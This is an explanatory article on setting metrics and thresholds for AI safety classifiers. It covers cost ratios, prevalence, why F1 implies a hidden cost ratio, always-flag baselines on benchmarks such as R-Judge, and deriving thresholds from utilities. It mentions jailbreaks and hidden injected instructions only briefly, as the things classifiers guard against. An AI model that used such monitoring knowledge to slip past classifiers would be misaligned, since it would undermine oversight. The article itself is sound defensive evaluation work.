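# Choosing metrics and thresholds for AI safety classifiers when missed harms and false alarms differ in cost

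## What a safety classifier decides and how it can be wrong

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or conduct for harm. AI companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots, image generators and agents to look for things such as weapons instructions, harassment, sexual material involving children, and signs that a user may be suicidal. Other software or a human reviewer then acts on the score, and may withhold an answer, suspend an account or, in extreme cases, make a report to the police.

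A safety classifier can miss a harm by letting a harmful case pass, or raise a false alarm by flagging a benign one. The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Someone who gets real help with a pathogen could go on to kill many people, while a student whose biology question is refused loses a few minutes. But a false alarm can be the worse mistake when the harm is less serious and the response is harsher, such as when police visit a novelist over a draft chapter. Most classifiers can be set to make fewer mistakes of one kind by allowing more of the other, so whoever runs one has to decide how to balance them based on how bad each mistake is.

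Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which uses the trade name "guardrail model" for a safety classifier, describes two common positions for the classifier. An input classifier reads the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. It can stop jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) early enough to save the cost of running the main model. An output classifier reads the main model's answer and catches harmful responses to innocent-looking requests, such as an inappropriate picture that an image generator makes from a harmless prompt. Some products use both classifiers and some use only one.

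An answer can also look harmless until someone reads it next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, reports that classifiers that examined outputs in isolation had weaknesses for this reason. The system it describes judges each answer together with the whole conversation.

### From score to action

According to OpenAI's guide, *Moderation*, the company's free moderation service takes text or images and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, with higher numbers indicating higher confidence. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and under 0.01 for every other category. The service flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence.

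The classifier flags a case when its score is at or above a threshold. Training the classifier to score cases takes data and computing time, but somebody picks the threshold afterwards and can change it in a minute.

Google lets developers who use its Gemini models choose from a few preset thresholds. According to Google's *Safety settings*, "Block few" stops only content with a high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" adds medium probability, and "Block most" adds low probability as well. The page also warns that the filter uses the probability of harm and ignores its severity. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would call the second more severe. Developers therefore have to account for severity themselves, most naturally when they set the threshold and decide what to do with flagged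 content.

Many people never choose a threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, notes that work in this area typically uses 0.5 and argues that this is often a poor choice. Results for two purpose-built classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, changed a great deal with the threshold, and both did best at around 0.1 on F1, a common summary score. The third model, a general-purpose one not fine-tuned for the task, tended to flag too much, and changing the threshold made little difference.

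The last step is to act on the score. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and suggests uses such as filtering, human review and intervening with an account. One score can trigger several actions, each with its own threshold. For example, a developer might log every message that scores above 0.3 but block only those above 0.9. OpenAI adds that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. A threshold is specific to one version of one classifier, so 0.9 may let through different messages after an upgrade.

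### The four outcomes

Each case is either harmful or benign, and the classifier either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Harmful case | Benign case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | caught harm (true positive) | false alarm (false positive) |
| **Not flagged** | missed harm (false negative) | correctly left alone (true negative) |

This table gives four rates, and nearly all descriptions of classifier performance use some combination of them. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, which equals one minus what is called specificity in medicine. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are harmful, and it does not depend on the classifier.

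The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 1% flags one benign case in a hundred, but most of its flags may still be wrong, as the example below shows.

Medicine has long used this table, and a prostate cancer example shows how the rates change when the threshold moves. In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) rework data on 2,162 men who had a biopsy, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The test is a blood marker divided by the size of the prostate. A cutoff of 0.08 flags 489 of the 499 men with cancer and 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, which gives a recall of 98%, a false alarm rate of 84% and a precision of 26%. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 lowers the false alarm rate to 43%, but recall drops to 72%. Lowering it to 0.05 raises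 recall to 99.6% but flags 97% of the men without cancer. Each cutoff gives one pair of recall and false alarm rate, called the test's operating point, and no cutoff does well on both. Monaghan and colleagues conclude that whoever picks the cutoff has to weigh the consequences of both errors.

For simplicity they also assume that the biopsy is always right. Safety classifiers have no equivalent test, so somebody has to decide which conversations belong in the "harmful" column, and careful people disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in conversations about mental health agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. They were judging answers, not users, but labels for harm are open to the same kind of disagreement, and any errors in the labels carry over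 into recall and precision. Even when a label is accurate as a description, as with the violence flag on the war film frame, whether it counts as a false alarm depends on whether the product is a film archive or an app for small children.

The four rates are tied together. Given any three, the fourth follows, and the version that matters most in practice gives precision:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

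The numerator of the precision formula is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged, so it covers every flag. When harm is rare, the formula multiplies recall by prevalence, which is close to zero, and the false alarm rate by one minus prevalence, which is close to one. A small false alarm rate can therefore produce many more false alarms than correct flags, even when recall is excellent.

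This is also why precision measured on a test set can be badly misleading. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) warns against calculating precision directly from a study that recruited equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because such a study artificially sets the prevalence at 50%. It recommends taking recall and the false alarm rate from the study, finding the real prevalence elsewhere, and putting all three into the formula for precision. Test sets for safety classifiers have the same problem. Of the three that Artificial Analysis used, one has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and another, drawn from real users of a public chatbot demo, is about 7% toxic.

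Harm in ordinary traffic can be far rarer than that. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. The share depends on whether one counts messages or people, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without its unit. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve.

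### One classifier at two settings

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. This prevalence of 0.1% is in the range that OpenAI reports. The company is considering two thresholds for its classifier. The higher threshold gives a narrow setting, which flags fewer conversations than the wide setting given by the lower threshold.

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
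|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 0.05% | 1% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 600 | 950 |
| Missed harms | 400 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 500 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 55% | 9% |

The numbers are invented but plausible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That is a share of all traffic and includes correct refusals, so it is not strictly a false alarm rate, but it shows that a deployed classifier can flag very little.

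The wide setting's precision is 9% because benign conversations far outnumber harmful ones in the company's traffic, not because the classifier is broken. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 benign conversations, which produces 9,990 false alarms. On a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations, the same classifier at the same setting would catch 950 harmful conversations and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 99%.

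Moving from the narrow setting to the wide one catches another 350 harmful conversations and adds about 9,490 false alarms, or roughly 27 for each extra harm caught. To choose between them, the company needs a cost ratio, r, which is the number of false alarms that are as bad as failing to act on one harmful case. Measured in false alarms, the narrow setting's errors total 400r + 500 and the wide setting's total 50r + 9,990. If r is 10, the totals are 4,500 for narrow and 10,490 for wide, so narrow is better. If r is 100, they are 40,500 and 14,990, so wide is better. The totals are equal when r is about 27, and the wide setting is better only above that.

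The same break-even follows from a general rule that Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give for comparing any two operating points. They add up the expected cost of misses and of false alarms, each weighted by how common its class is, and ask when two points come out equal. Solving their equation for the cost ratio gives:

break-even r = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (rise in false alarm rate / rise in recall)

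In this example, the break-even is 999 × 0.0095 / 0.35, or about 27.1. It depends on prevalence as well as recall and the false alarm rate. If 10,000 of the million conversations were harmful instead of 1,000, and both rates stayed the same, the break-even would fall to about 2.7.

Whether one missed harm is worse than 27 false alarms depends on what the harm is and on what a flag does to people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a company that launched a model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model instead, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Few people would hesitate to accept 27 slightly worse answers to avoid possibly helping with a biological weapon, or to let one rude message through to avoid 27 wrongful police reports.

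Common metrics disagree about which setting is better. Recall is higher at the wide setting, and precision is higher at the narrow one. Accuracy, the share of all cases the classifier gets right, is 99.91% for the narrow setting and 99.0% for the wide one, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than the wide setting. Provost and Fawcett make this point with the same ratio of 999 benign cases to one harmful case, and observe that accuracy treats the two errors as equally costly, which they rarely are. Artificial Analysis ranks classifiers by their average F1, but tells readers that the right one depends on what a miss and a needless refusal would cost their product. A company that wants a single number to choose between the two settings therefore has to check whether that number reflects the prevalence in its own traffic and its own view of the cost ratio, and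 if not, what values it uses instead.

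## What the F1 score rewards

F1 is a popular choice of single number because it covers missed harms and false alarms in one formula. Write TP for the harmful cases a classifier catches, FP for its false alarms and FN for its missed harms. Then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0 for a classifier that catches nothing and 1 for one that makes no mistakes. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers, so high recall cannot make up for very low precision. A classifier with 100% recall and 1% precision has an F1 of 0.02, although the ordinary average of the two is about 0.5.

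*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the score to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on document search. A search engine's designer cares about the relevant documents it finds and the irrelevant ones it returns, but not about the millions of irrelevant ones it leaves out. F1 later spread to text classification, computer vision and medicine, but Christen and colleagues found that many papers give no reason for using it, or say only that others in the field do.

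In the running example, F1 ranks the two settings differently depending on the data.

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| F1 on the company's traffic (1,000 harmful in 1,000,000) | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Both rows use the same classifier and the same two thresholds, and differ only in the number of benign conversations. With these recall and false alarm rates, the F1 ranking of the two thresholds reverses at a prevalence of about 1.6%.

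Measuring F1 on real traffic would fix the problem with prevalence, but not the one with costs. The F1 formula doesn't include the cost ratio r, so the narrow setting gets the higher F1 on that traffic whether the harm is a rude joke or a pathogen, even when r is far above the break-even of about 27.

### The cost ratio hidden in F1

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 implicitly sets a cost ratio. F1's denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of harmful cases plus the number of flagged cases. Suppose the company flags one more conversation, which has a probability p of being harmful. The flag adds 2p on average to the numerator, 2TP, and always adds 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1, which means p must be greater than F1/2.

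Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result that the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 any threshold can reach. This assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the conversations scored 0.3 are harmful. Two classifiers in *SEA-SafeguardBench* had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. If their scores were calibrated, their best F1 would be only about 0.2, so if either classifier does much better than that, its scores are too low to read as probabilities.

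Someone who does have a cost ratio should flag a case when its probability of harm is above 1/(1+r), as the next section derives. Setting 1/(1+r) equal to F/2, where F is the best attainable F1, gives the cost ratio that F1 implies:

implied r = (2 − F) / F

| Best attainable F1 | Threshold that reaches it | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |

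The weight F1 gives a missed harm relative to a false alarm therefore depends on how good the classifier is. If a classifier's best F1 is 0.2, maximizing F1 means accepting nine false alarms to catch one more harmful case. If its best F1 is 0.9, it means accepting just over one. Suppose a company replaces the first classifier with the second and sets the threshold to maximize F1 each time. A conversation with a 30% chance of being about a planned attack would be flagged under the old threshold but not under the new one, even though an attack would be just as harmful.

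In ordinary cost-sensitive decisions, the threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors. Lipton and colleagues explain that under F1 it also depends on the other items in the batch. In their example, an item with a 10% probability is worth flagging if it has the highest probability in its batch. If the batch instead has many other items, all with a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold is 1/3, and the same item is no longer worth flagging.

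F1 can never exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it can never exceed 0.5, and the implied ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost can never fall below 1. F1 is therefore unsuitable when a false alarm is worse than a miss. For example, wrongly reporting a rude message to the police does more damage than letting the message through.

The number of false alarms F1 accepts per extra harm caught also explains why the two settings swapped places. Switching settings raises F1 only if it adds fewer than (2 − F)/F false alarms per extra harm caught, where F is now the F1 of the company's starting setting. On the traffic, the narrow setting's F1 of 0.57 gives a limit of 2.5 false alarms per extra harm, and the wide setting adds 27. On the balanced test set, the limit is about 1.7 and the wide setting adds only 0.03.

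Two classifiers with the same F1 can therefore have very different costs. Christen and colleagues give an example with 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. One classifier misses 105 positives and raises 12 false alarms. The other misses 20 and raises 148. Both have an F1 of 0.769, but their costs are equal only if a miss costs 1.6 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 10 times as much, the first classifier's errors cost the equivalent of 1,062 false alarms and the second's cost 348. Christen and colleagues advise never reporting F1 without precision and recall.

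Hand and Christen raise a similar objection in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*. They studied record linkage, which means deciding whether two database entries describe the same person, and showed that F1 can also be written as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall. The weight on recall is the number of truly positive cases divided by the sum of that number and the number flagged. In the running example, recall gets 48% of the weight at the narrow setting but only 8% at the wide one, even though the purpose of the wide setting is high recall. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method being evaluated.

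### F-beta

F1 has a weighted version, which looks like the obvious repair:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score equals F1 when β = 1. Larger values of β give more weight to recall, and people who worry more about misses often use F2. Van Rijsbergen described β as how many times as important recall is to a user as precision. He defined this by the ratio of recall to precision at which the user would trade a little of one for an equal amount of the other. In the formula, this happens when recall is β times precision.

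β is therefore a statement about two percentages with different denominators. Recall is a share of harmful cases and precision is a share of flags, so a one-point gain in either can stand for very different numbers of people. A cost ratio compares one missed harm with one false alarm. Written with counts, F-beta is (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP), which makes it tempting to read β² as the cost ratio, but that is wrong as well. The argument used for F1 gives an implied cost ratio of (1 + β² − F)/F, where F is now the best attainable F-beta. For F2 this is about 4.6 if the best attainable score is 0.9, and 24 if it is 0.2. It equals β² only for a perfect classifier.

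On the company's traffic, F2 is 0.59 for the narrow setting and 0.32 for the wide one, so the narrow setting still scores higher. The two scores tie when β is about 4, which makes β² about 16, but the settings are equally good at a cost ratio of 27. The company could work out the right β from a cost ratio, but it would first need to know the classifier's best score, which itself changes with β. The right β would also differ for each classifier, so the company would no longer be comparing them on one measure.

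### Flagging everything

A policy of flagging every case misses nothing, and all the benign cases become false alarms. If π is the prevalence, then TP is π, FP is 1 − π and FN is 0, each as a share of all cases. The score is:

F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

This is 0.002 on the company's traffic and 0.67 on a balanced test set. Someone could easily mistake 0.67 for the score of a mediocre but working classifier.

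*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) describes language software whose developers had raised its F-score by making it guess. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so the software labeled it a noun every time. That gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95, even though the software can't tell a noun from a verb. Powers notes that a better system can get a worse F-score.

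Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximizes expected F1, however rare the target is. They saw this effect when they tagged biomedical articles with 26,853 possible labels and chose thresholds to maximize the average F1 across labels. Several very rare labels, including "Platypus", ended up on more than a third of the test articles. The classifier could hardly recognize a platypus article, so the best F1 for that label was below 0.001, and the threshold was half that F1. A moderation team that tunes a separate threshold for each category of harm could have the same problem in the categories where its classifier is weakest.

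Flagging everything would have earned a good F1 score on at least one safety benchmark. For *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 records of AI agents at work and asked language models to judge whether each agent had acted unsafely. They ranked the models by F1, and only GPT-4o, at 74%, did significantly better than random guessing, which scored 51%. But 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time would have scored 69%, higher than every model they tested except GPT-4o.

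Their detailed results show this effect on records in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the agent's data. Llama 2 7B labeled 91.5% of the unsafe records unsafe, but also 92.5% of the safe ones, and its F1 was 63%. Mistral 7B v0.2 labeled 15.5% of the unsafe records and 8.9% of the safe ones unsafe. It flagged far too few unsafe records, but it had at least some ability to distinguish them from safe ones, yet its F1 was 25%.

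Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited R-Judge and three other agent-safety benchmarks. They reran R-Judge on models released in 2024 and 2025, of which 21 gave usable answers. Always answering "unsafe" scored an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702 and wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 96% of them, but its F1 was also about 0.70, calculated from the rates that Wang and colleagues report.

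Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign cases not flagged, clearly separates those two models, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving the same answer for every case scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy includes an implicit assumption about costs, so it can't replace a cost ratio, but it exposes a model that flags everything.

The audit shows that an F1 score means little without the prevalence of the test set. It does not show that R-Judge's records are bad, and newer models may all easily score above 0.69. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the always-flag score in seconds, and a benchmark that ranks by F1 should include that score in its table.

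### A review of 32 measures

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), medical statisticians Van Calster, Collins and colleagues checked 32 measures, including F1, for two properties. Seventeen measures had both, fourteen had one, and only F1 had neither.

The first property is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities should score, on average, at least as well as any other model. The 2024 preprint of the review, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, shows what can happen when a measure is not proper. Its example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, which helps doctors choose between extensive and conservative surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary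 extensive operations for each one on a woman with cancer. In data on 894 women, the model's probabilities were too low, and 23% more tumors were malignant than it had predicted.

Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities. More women crossed the 10% threshold, so recall improved and false alarms increased. Measures with the first property improved or stayed the same, including net benefit, which weights the two errors by their stated relative harm and has its own section below. F1 got worse. At an F1 of around 0.8, the metric weights a missed cancer about 1.4 times as heavily as an unnecessary operation, whereas the 10% threshold implies a ratio of nine. At that lower weight, the additional cancers caught didn't make up for the additional unnecessary operations.

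In the same data, the model's F1 was 0.82 at the 10% threshold, so its best attainable F1 is at least 0.82. With corrected probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 would therefore be at least 41%, above the 5% to 40% range that clinicians from several countries had considered reasonable.

The second property is that a measure should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the costs of errors. The reviewers think F1 does neither. It ignores the benign cases that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, which implies a judgment about what matters that isn't based on anyone's costs.

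F1's place at the bottom of the list is less damning than it sounds. Its first failing, being improper at most thresholds a doctor would choose, is shared by accuracy and every other measure of that type in the review. The review also concerns medicine, and Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that correctly ignored cases may hardly matter in some other fields. But the gap between 10% and 41% does not depend on either point, and it would arise just as easily for a safety classifier.

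### Averaging F1 across datasets

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis published a guardrail comparison whose headline number is the average F1 over three datasets: WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). Each dataset counts equally, so that ToxicChat does not dominate the average because of its size.

F1 depends heavily on the prevalence of unsafe prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Flagging everything would score 0.13 and 0.62. Going from flagging everything to perfect classification would therefore add 0.87 on ToxicChat but only 0.38 on XSTest. Lipton and colleagues describe this effect in general. An equal-weight average of F1 scores gives extra influence to the dataset where the target is rarest.

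Such an average is also hard to interpret. Powers writes, "If we are talking F-measure, we don't know what we are talking about". An average recall is still a share of harmful cases, and an average precision is still a share of flags. But F1 divides the harms caught by the midpoint between the number of harmful cases and the number of flags, which is not the count of any actual group of cases.

Besides the average F1 score, Artificial Analysis plots recall against the share of safe content that each classifier allows, because F1 "does not show where the errors come from". For clinical tools and child safety, it says that recall on the harms specific to the product matters more than aggregate F1. A company that has a cost ratio in mind and knows how prevalent harmful content is in its own traffic can get most of what it needs from that plot, but not from the average.

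### Where F1 is good enough

The oldest defense of F1 is that some tasks have no meaningful count of correctly ignored cases. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) lists document search, fraud detection and record linkage as fields where leaving out that count can be appropriate, and medical diagnosis as one where the count can matter. Even Powers accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class.

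Safety classifiers look more like diagnosis, because the company knows how many benign conversations it left alone, and each one represents a user who got an answer. F1 leaves out this count, but that is a smaller problem than its critics often suggest. The weighted total from the first section, r times the missed harms plus the false alarms, leaves it out too. For a fixed set of traffic, every extra false alarm means one fewer benign conversation left alone, so counting false alarms already accounts for both. The problem with F1 is the weight it gives a missed harm, and adding the benign cases back in would not by itself correct that.

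F1 is also better than accuracy when harm is rare. The classifier that never flags anything, which beat the wide setting on accuracy, has an F1 of 0. This is an advantage, but accuracy is a weak metric to compare against. Regardless of what the harm is, accuracy implies a fixed cost ratio of 1, while F1 implies one that starts at 1 and rises as the classifier gets worse.

People who publish leaderboards also need to rank models without knowing each reader's costs. F1 works well for this when one classifier has both a higher recall and a lower false alarm rate than another on the same data, because its F1 is then higher at any prevalence. The ranking becomes unreliable when one classifier catches more harms and the other raises fewer false alarms, which is when people most want help choosing.

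To use F1 fairly in those cases, Hand and Christen suggest setting the thresholds so that every classifier flags the same number of items. That suits a company whose reviewers can read, say, 2,000 conversations a day. But when the number of flags is equal, the classifier with the highest F1 also has the highest recall, so the company might as well report recall.

The implied cost ratio is sometimes about right. A forum that filters insults with a good classifier may think that one missed insult is as bad as one or two wrongly hidden posts, and maximizing F1 would then give it a sensible threshold. The implied ratio is likely far too low for weapons instructions, and it is too high for police reports over minor offenses.

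A single number can still be used to compare classifiers. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a weighted error rate, which multiplies the missed harms by one weight and the false alarms by another, adds them up and divides by the number of cases. If the first weight is r times the second, this rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the cost total. It is as easy to compute as F1, but somebody has to state r before using it.

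## Deriving a threshold from costs

A company that has stated a cost ratio can calculate its threshold directly, without comparing settings two at a time. The calculation gives each of the four possible outcomes a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. With a flag in place of the treatment, the utilities are:

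| | Harmful case | Benign case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | U1 | U2 |
| **Not flagged** | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. On average, flagging it yields p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2, and leaving it alone yields p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. Flagging is at least as good when:

p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2 ≥ p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Moving the terms with p to one side and the terms with 1 − p to the other gives:

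p × (U1 − U3) ≥ (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

Call U1 − U3 the gain from acting on a harmful case, B, and U4 − U2 the loss from acting on a benign one, C. The condition is now p × B ≥ (1 − p) × C, and solving it for p gives the rule:

flag when p ≥ C / (B + C)

Dividing the threshold's numerator and denominator by C gives 1/(1 + r), where r = B/C is the cost ratio. At this threshold probability, acting and not acting are equally good.

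In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) quote utilities for colorectal cancer that show the arithmetic. A missed cancer scores −100. A cancer found early scores −11, because the procedure is risky and some patients die anyway. A procedure on a healthy person scores −1, and leaving that person alone scores 0. B is therefore 100 − 11 = 89, C is 1, and the threshold is C/(B + C) = 1/90, or about 1.1%.

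| Cost ratio r | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

With r at 100, the company should flag even conversations that have a 99% chance of being benign. When r is below 1, the threshold is above 50%. For example, if a wrongful police report is ten times as bad as failing to report a minor offense, r is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%, a value that maximizing F1 could never produce.

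In the running example, an average conversation has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is ten times the threshold in the last row of the table. A company with that row's cost ratio of 10,000 should therefore flag even average conversations, and exempt only those that its classifier puts at less than a tenth of the average risk.

The rule applies to each conversation separately, so a setting's overall precision can be misleading. Of the conversations that the wide setting adds to the narrow one, 3.6% are harmful, which is the threshold probability at the break-even cost ratio of 27. If r is 15, the threshold is 6.25%. The wide setting's precision of 9% is above that, so the wide setting is better than flagging nothing. But the conversations it adds to the narrow setting are mostly not worth flagging, so the narrow setting is better still.

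### The gain from acting

B is the amount by which a flag reduces the cost of a harmful case, which can be much smaller than the full cost of the harm. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, cite a 1991 estimate of the cost of each outcome of a lead poisoning test. A missed case costs $6,159, but a detected case still costs $4,361, because treatment is expensive and prevents only part of the damage. A false alarm costs $168 and a correct negative result $63. B is therefore $1,798 and C is $105, which gives a cost ratio of 17 and a threshold of 5.5%. Using the full $6,159 as B would give a threshold of 1.7%.

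Often a flag has the same cost in every case, harmful or benign. Suppose it prevents a share e of a harm of size L. Then B is e × L − C, and the threshold simplifies to:

C / (e × L)

If the flag prevents the whole harm, the threshold is C/L. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) bases this form on a cost model from 1922. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the version for partial prevention, where e is how well the treatment works.

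If a harm is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and a flag always prevents it, the threshold is 0.1%. If a flag prevents it only one time in a hundred, perhaps because most people who are refused ask another model, the threshold is 10%. If a flag prevents it less than one time in a thousand, flagging isn't worth it even when the company is certain that the conversation is harmful. Setting r therefore requires an estimate of how often a flag prevents the harm, which a later section covers, as well as how severe the harm is.

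If acting makes a harmful case worse, B is negative and the company should never flag. A police visit, for example, could deepen a suicidal person's crisis. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) calls a table of costs reasonable only if the wrong decision costs more than the right one in both harmful and harmless cases.

Elkan also recommends measuring all four outcomes from one baseline, the situation before the decision. His example is a cost table from a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. This mistake makes the bank's totals wrong but doesn't change the threshold, because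 B is still 5 and C is still 1. Counting a harm twice does change the threshold. If a company assigns a cost of 100 to missing an attack and also credits a catch with 100 for preventing the same attack, B doubles, and the threshold falls to about half of what it should be.

The probability p can be double counted in a similar way. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. The drug is meant to prevent the second clot, which doctors diagnose only when it appears, so the probability of that clot can easily enter both p and the utilities. For a safety classifier, p should be the probability of what the label describes. If the label means "asks for help with a weapon", B is the average gain over everyone who asks, including the many who would never have built one.

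### From medicine to machine learning

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the treatment threshold in 1975. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists its assumptions: the patient has one possible illness, an effective treatment exists, and the gains and losses are finite. The last assumption matters for catastrophic harms, because treating a pandemic as infinitely bad gives a threshold of zero, and the classifier would then have to block every question with any chance of contributing to one.

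Gouvernet and colleagues add that utilities are hard to measure, but rough numbers still work because a doctor can vary them and see whether the decision changes. Rough numbers are often good enough for a safety classifier too. If one manager thinks r is 50 and another thinks it is 200, their thresholds are 2% and 0.5%. They disagree only about conversations with probabilities between those thresholds, which may be a small part of the traffic.

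Pauker and Kassirer extended the method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats immediately above the upper one. A company with human reviewers can similarly do nothing, send the case to a reviewer, or act immediately.

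When several actions are available, each one has to be better than the next mildest action, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose that switching a user to a weaker model gains 50 if the conversation is harmful and loses 1 if it is benign, while suspending the account gains 150 and loses 100. Switching is worthwhile when the probability that the conversation is harmful is above about 2%. Suspension is better than doing nothing above 40%, but at that probability the company would already have switched the user. Compared with switching, suspension gains only 100 more if the conversation is harmful and loses 99 more if it is benign, so its threshold is about 50%.

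Elkan brought the rule to machine learning at a time when people often handled unequal costs by changing the training data. A standard learning algorithm effectively uses a threshold of 0.5, so they removed benign examples to make it flag more. Elkan calculated that keeping one benign example in r gives the effect of a cost ratio of r. But he argued against this approach because it hardly changes what common methods learn. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards, which also avoids retraining when costs change.

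His advice assumes that the model can get the probabilities right. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, moving the threshold is no longer the best approach, and the best model depends on the cost ratio. A small classifier that screens every message could well be too simple, so a company with a very high r has some reason to train the classifier for that r as well as move the threshold.

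### Prevalence and cost as separate factors

Another form of the rule, from signal detection theory, uses odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. A threshold probability of 1/(1 + r) is the same as odds of 1/r. Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook helped establish it in psychology.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a conversation is harmful are the odds before anyone looks at it, prevalence/(1 − prevalence), multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful conversations get a certain score than benign ones do. The company should therefore flag when:

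likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (1 / r)

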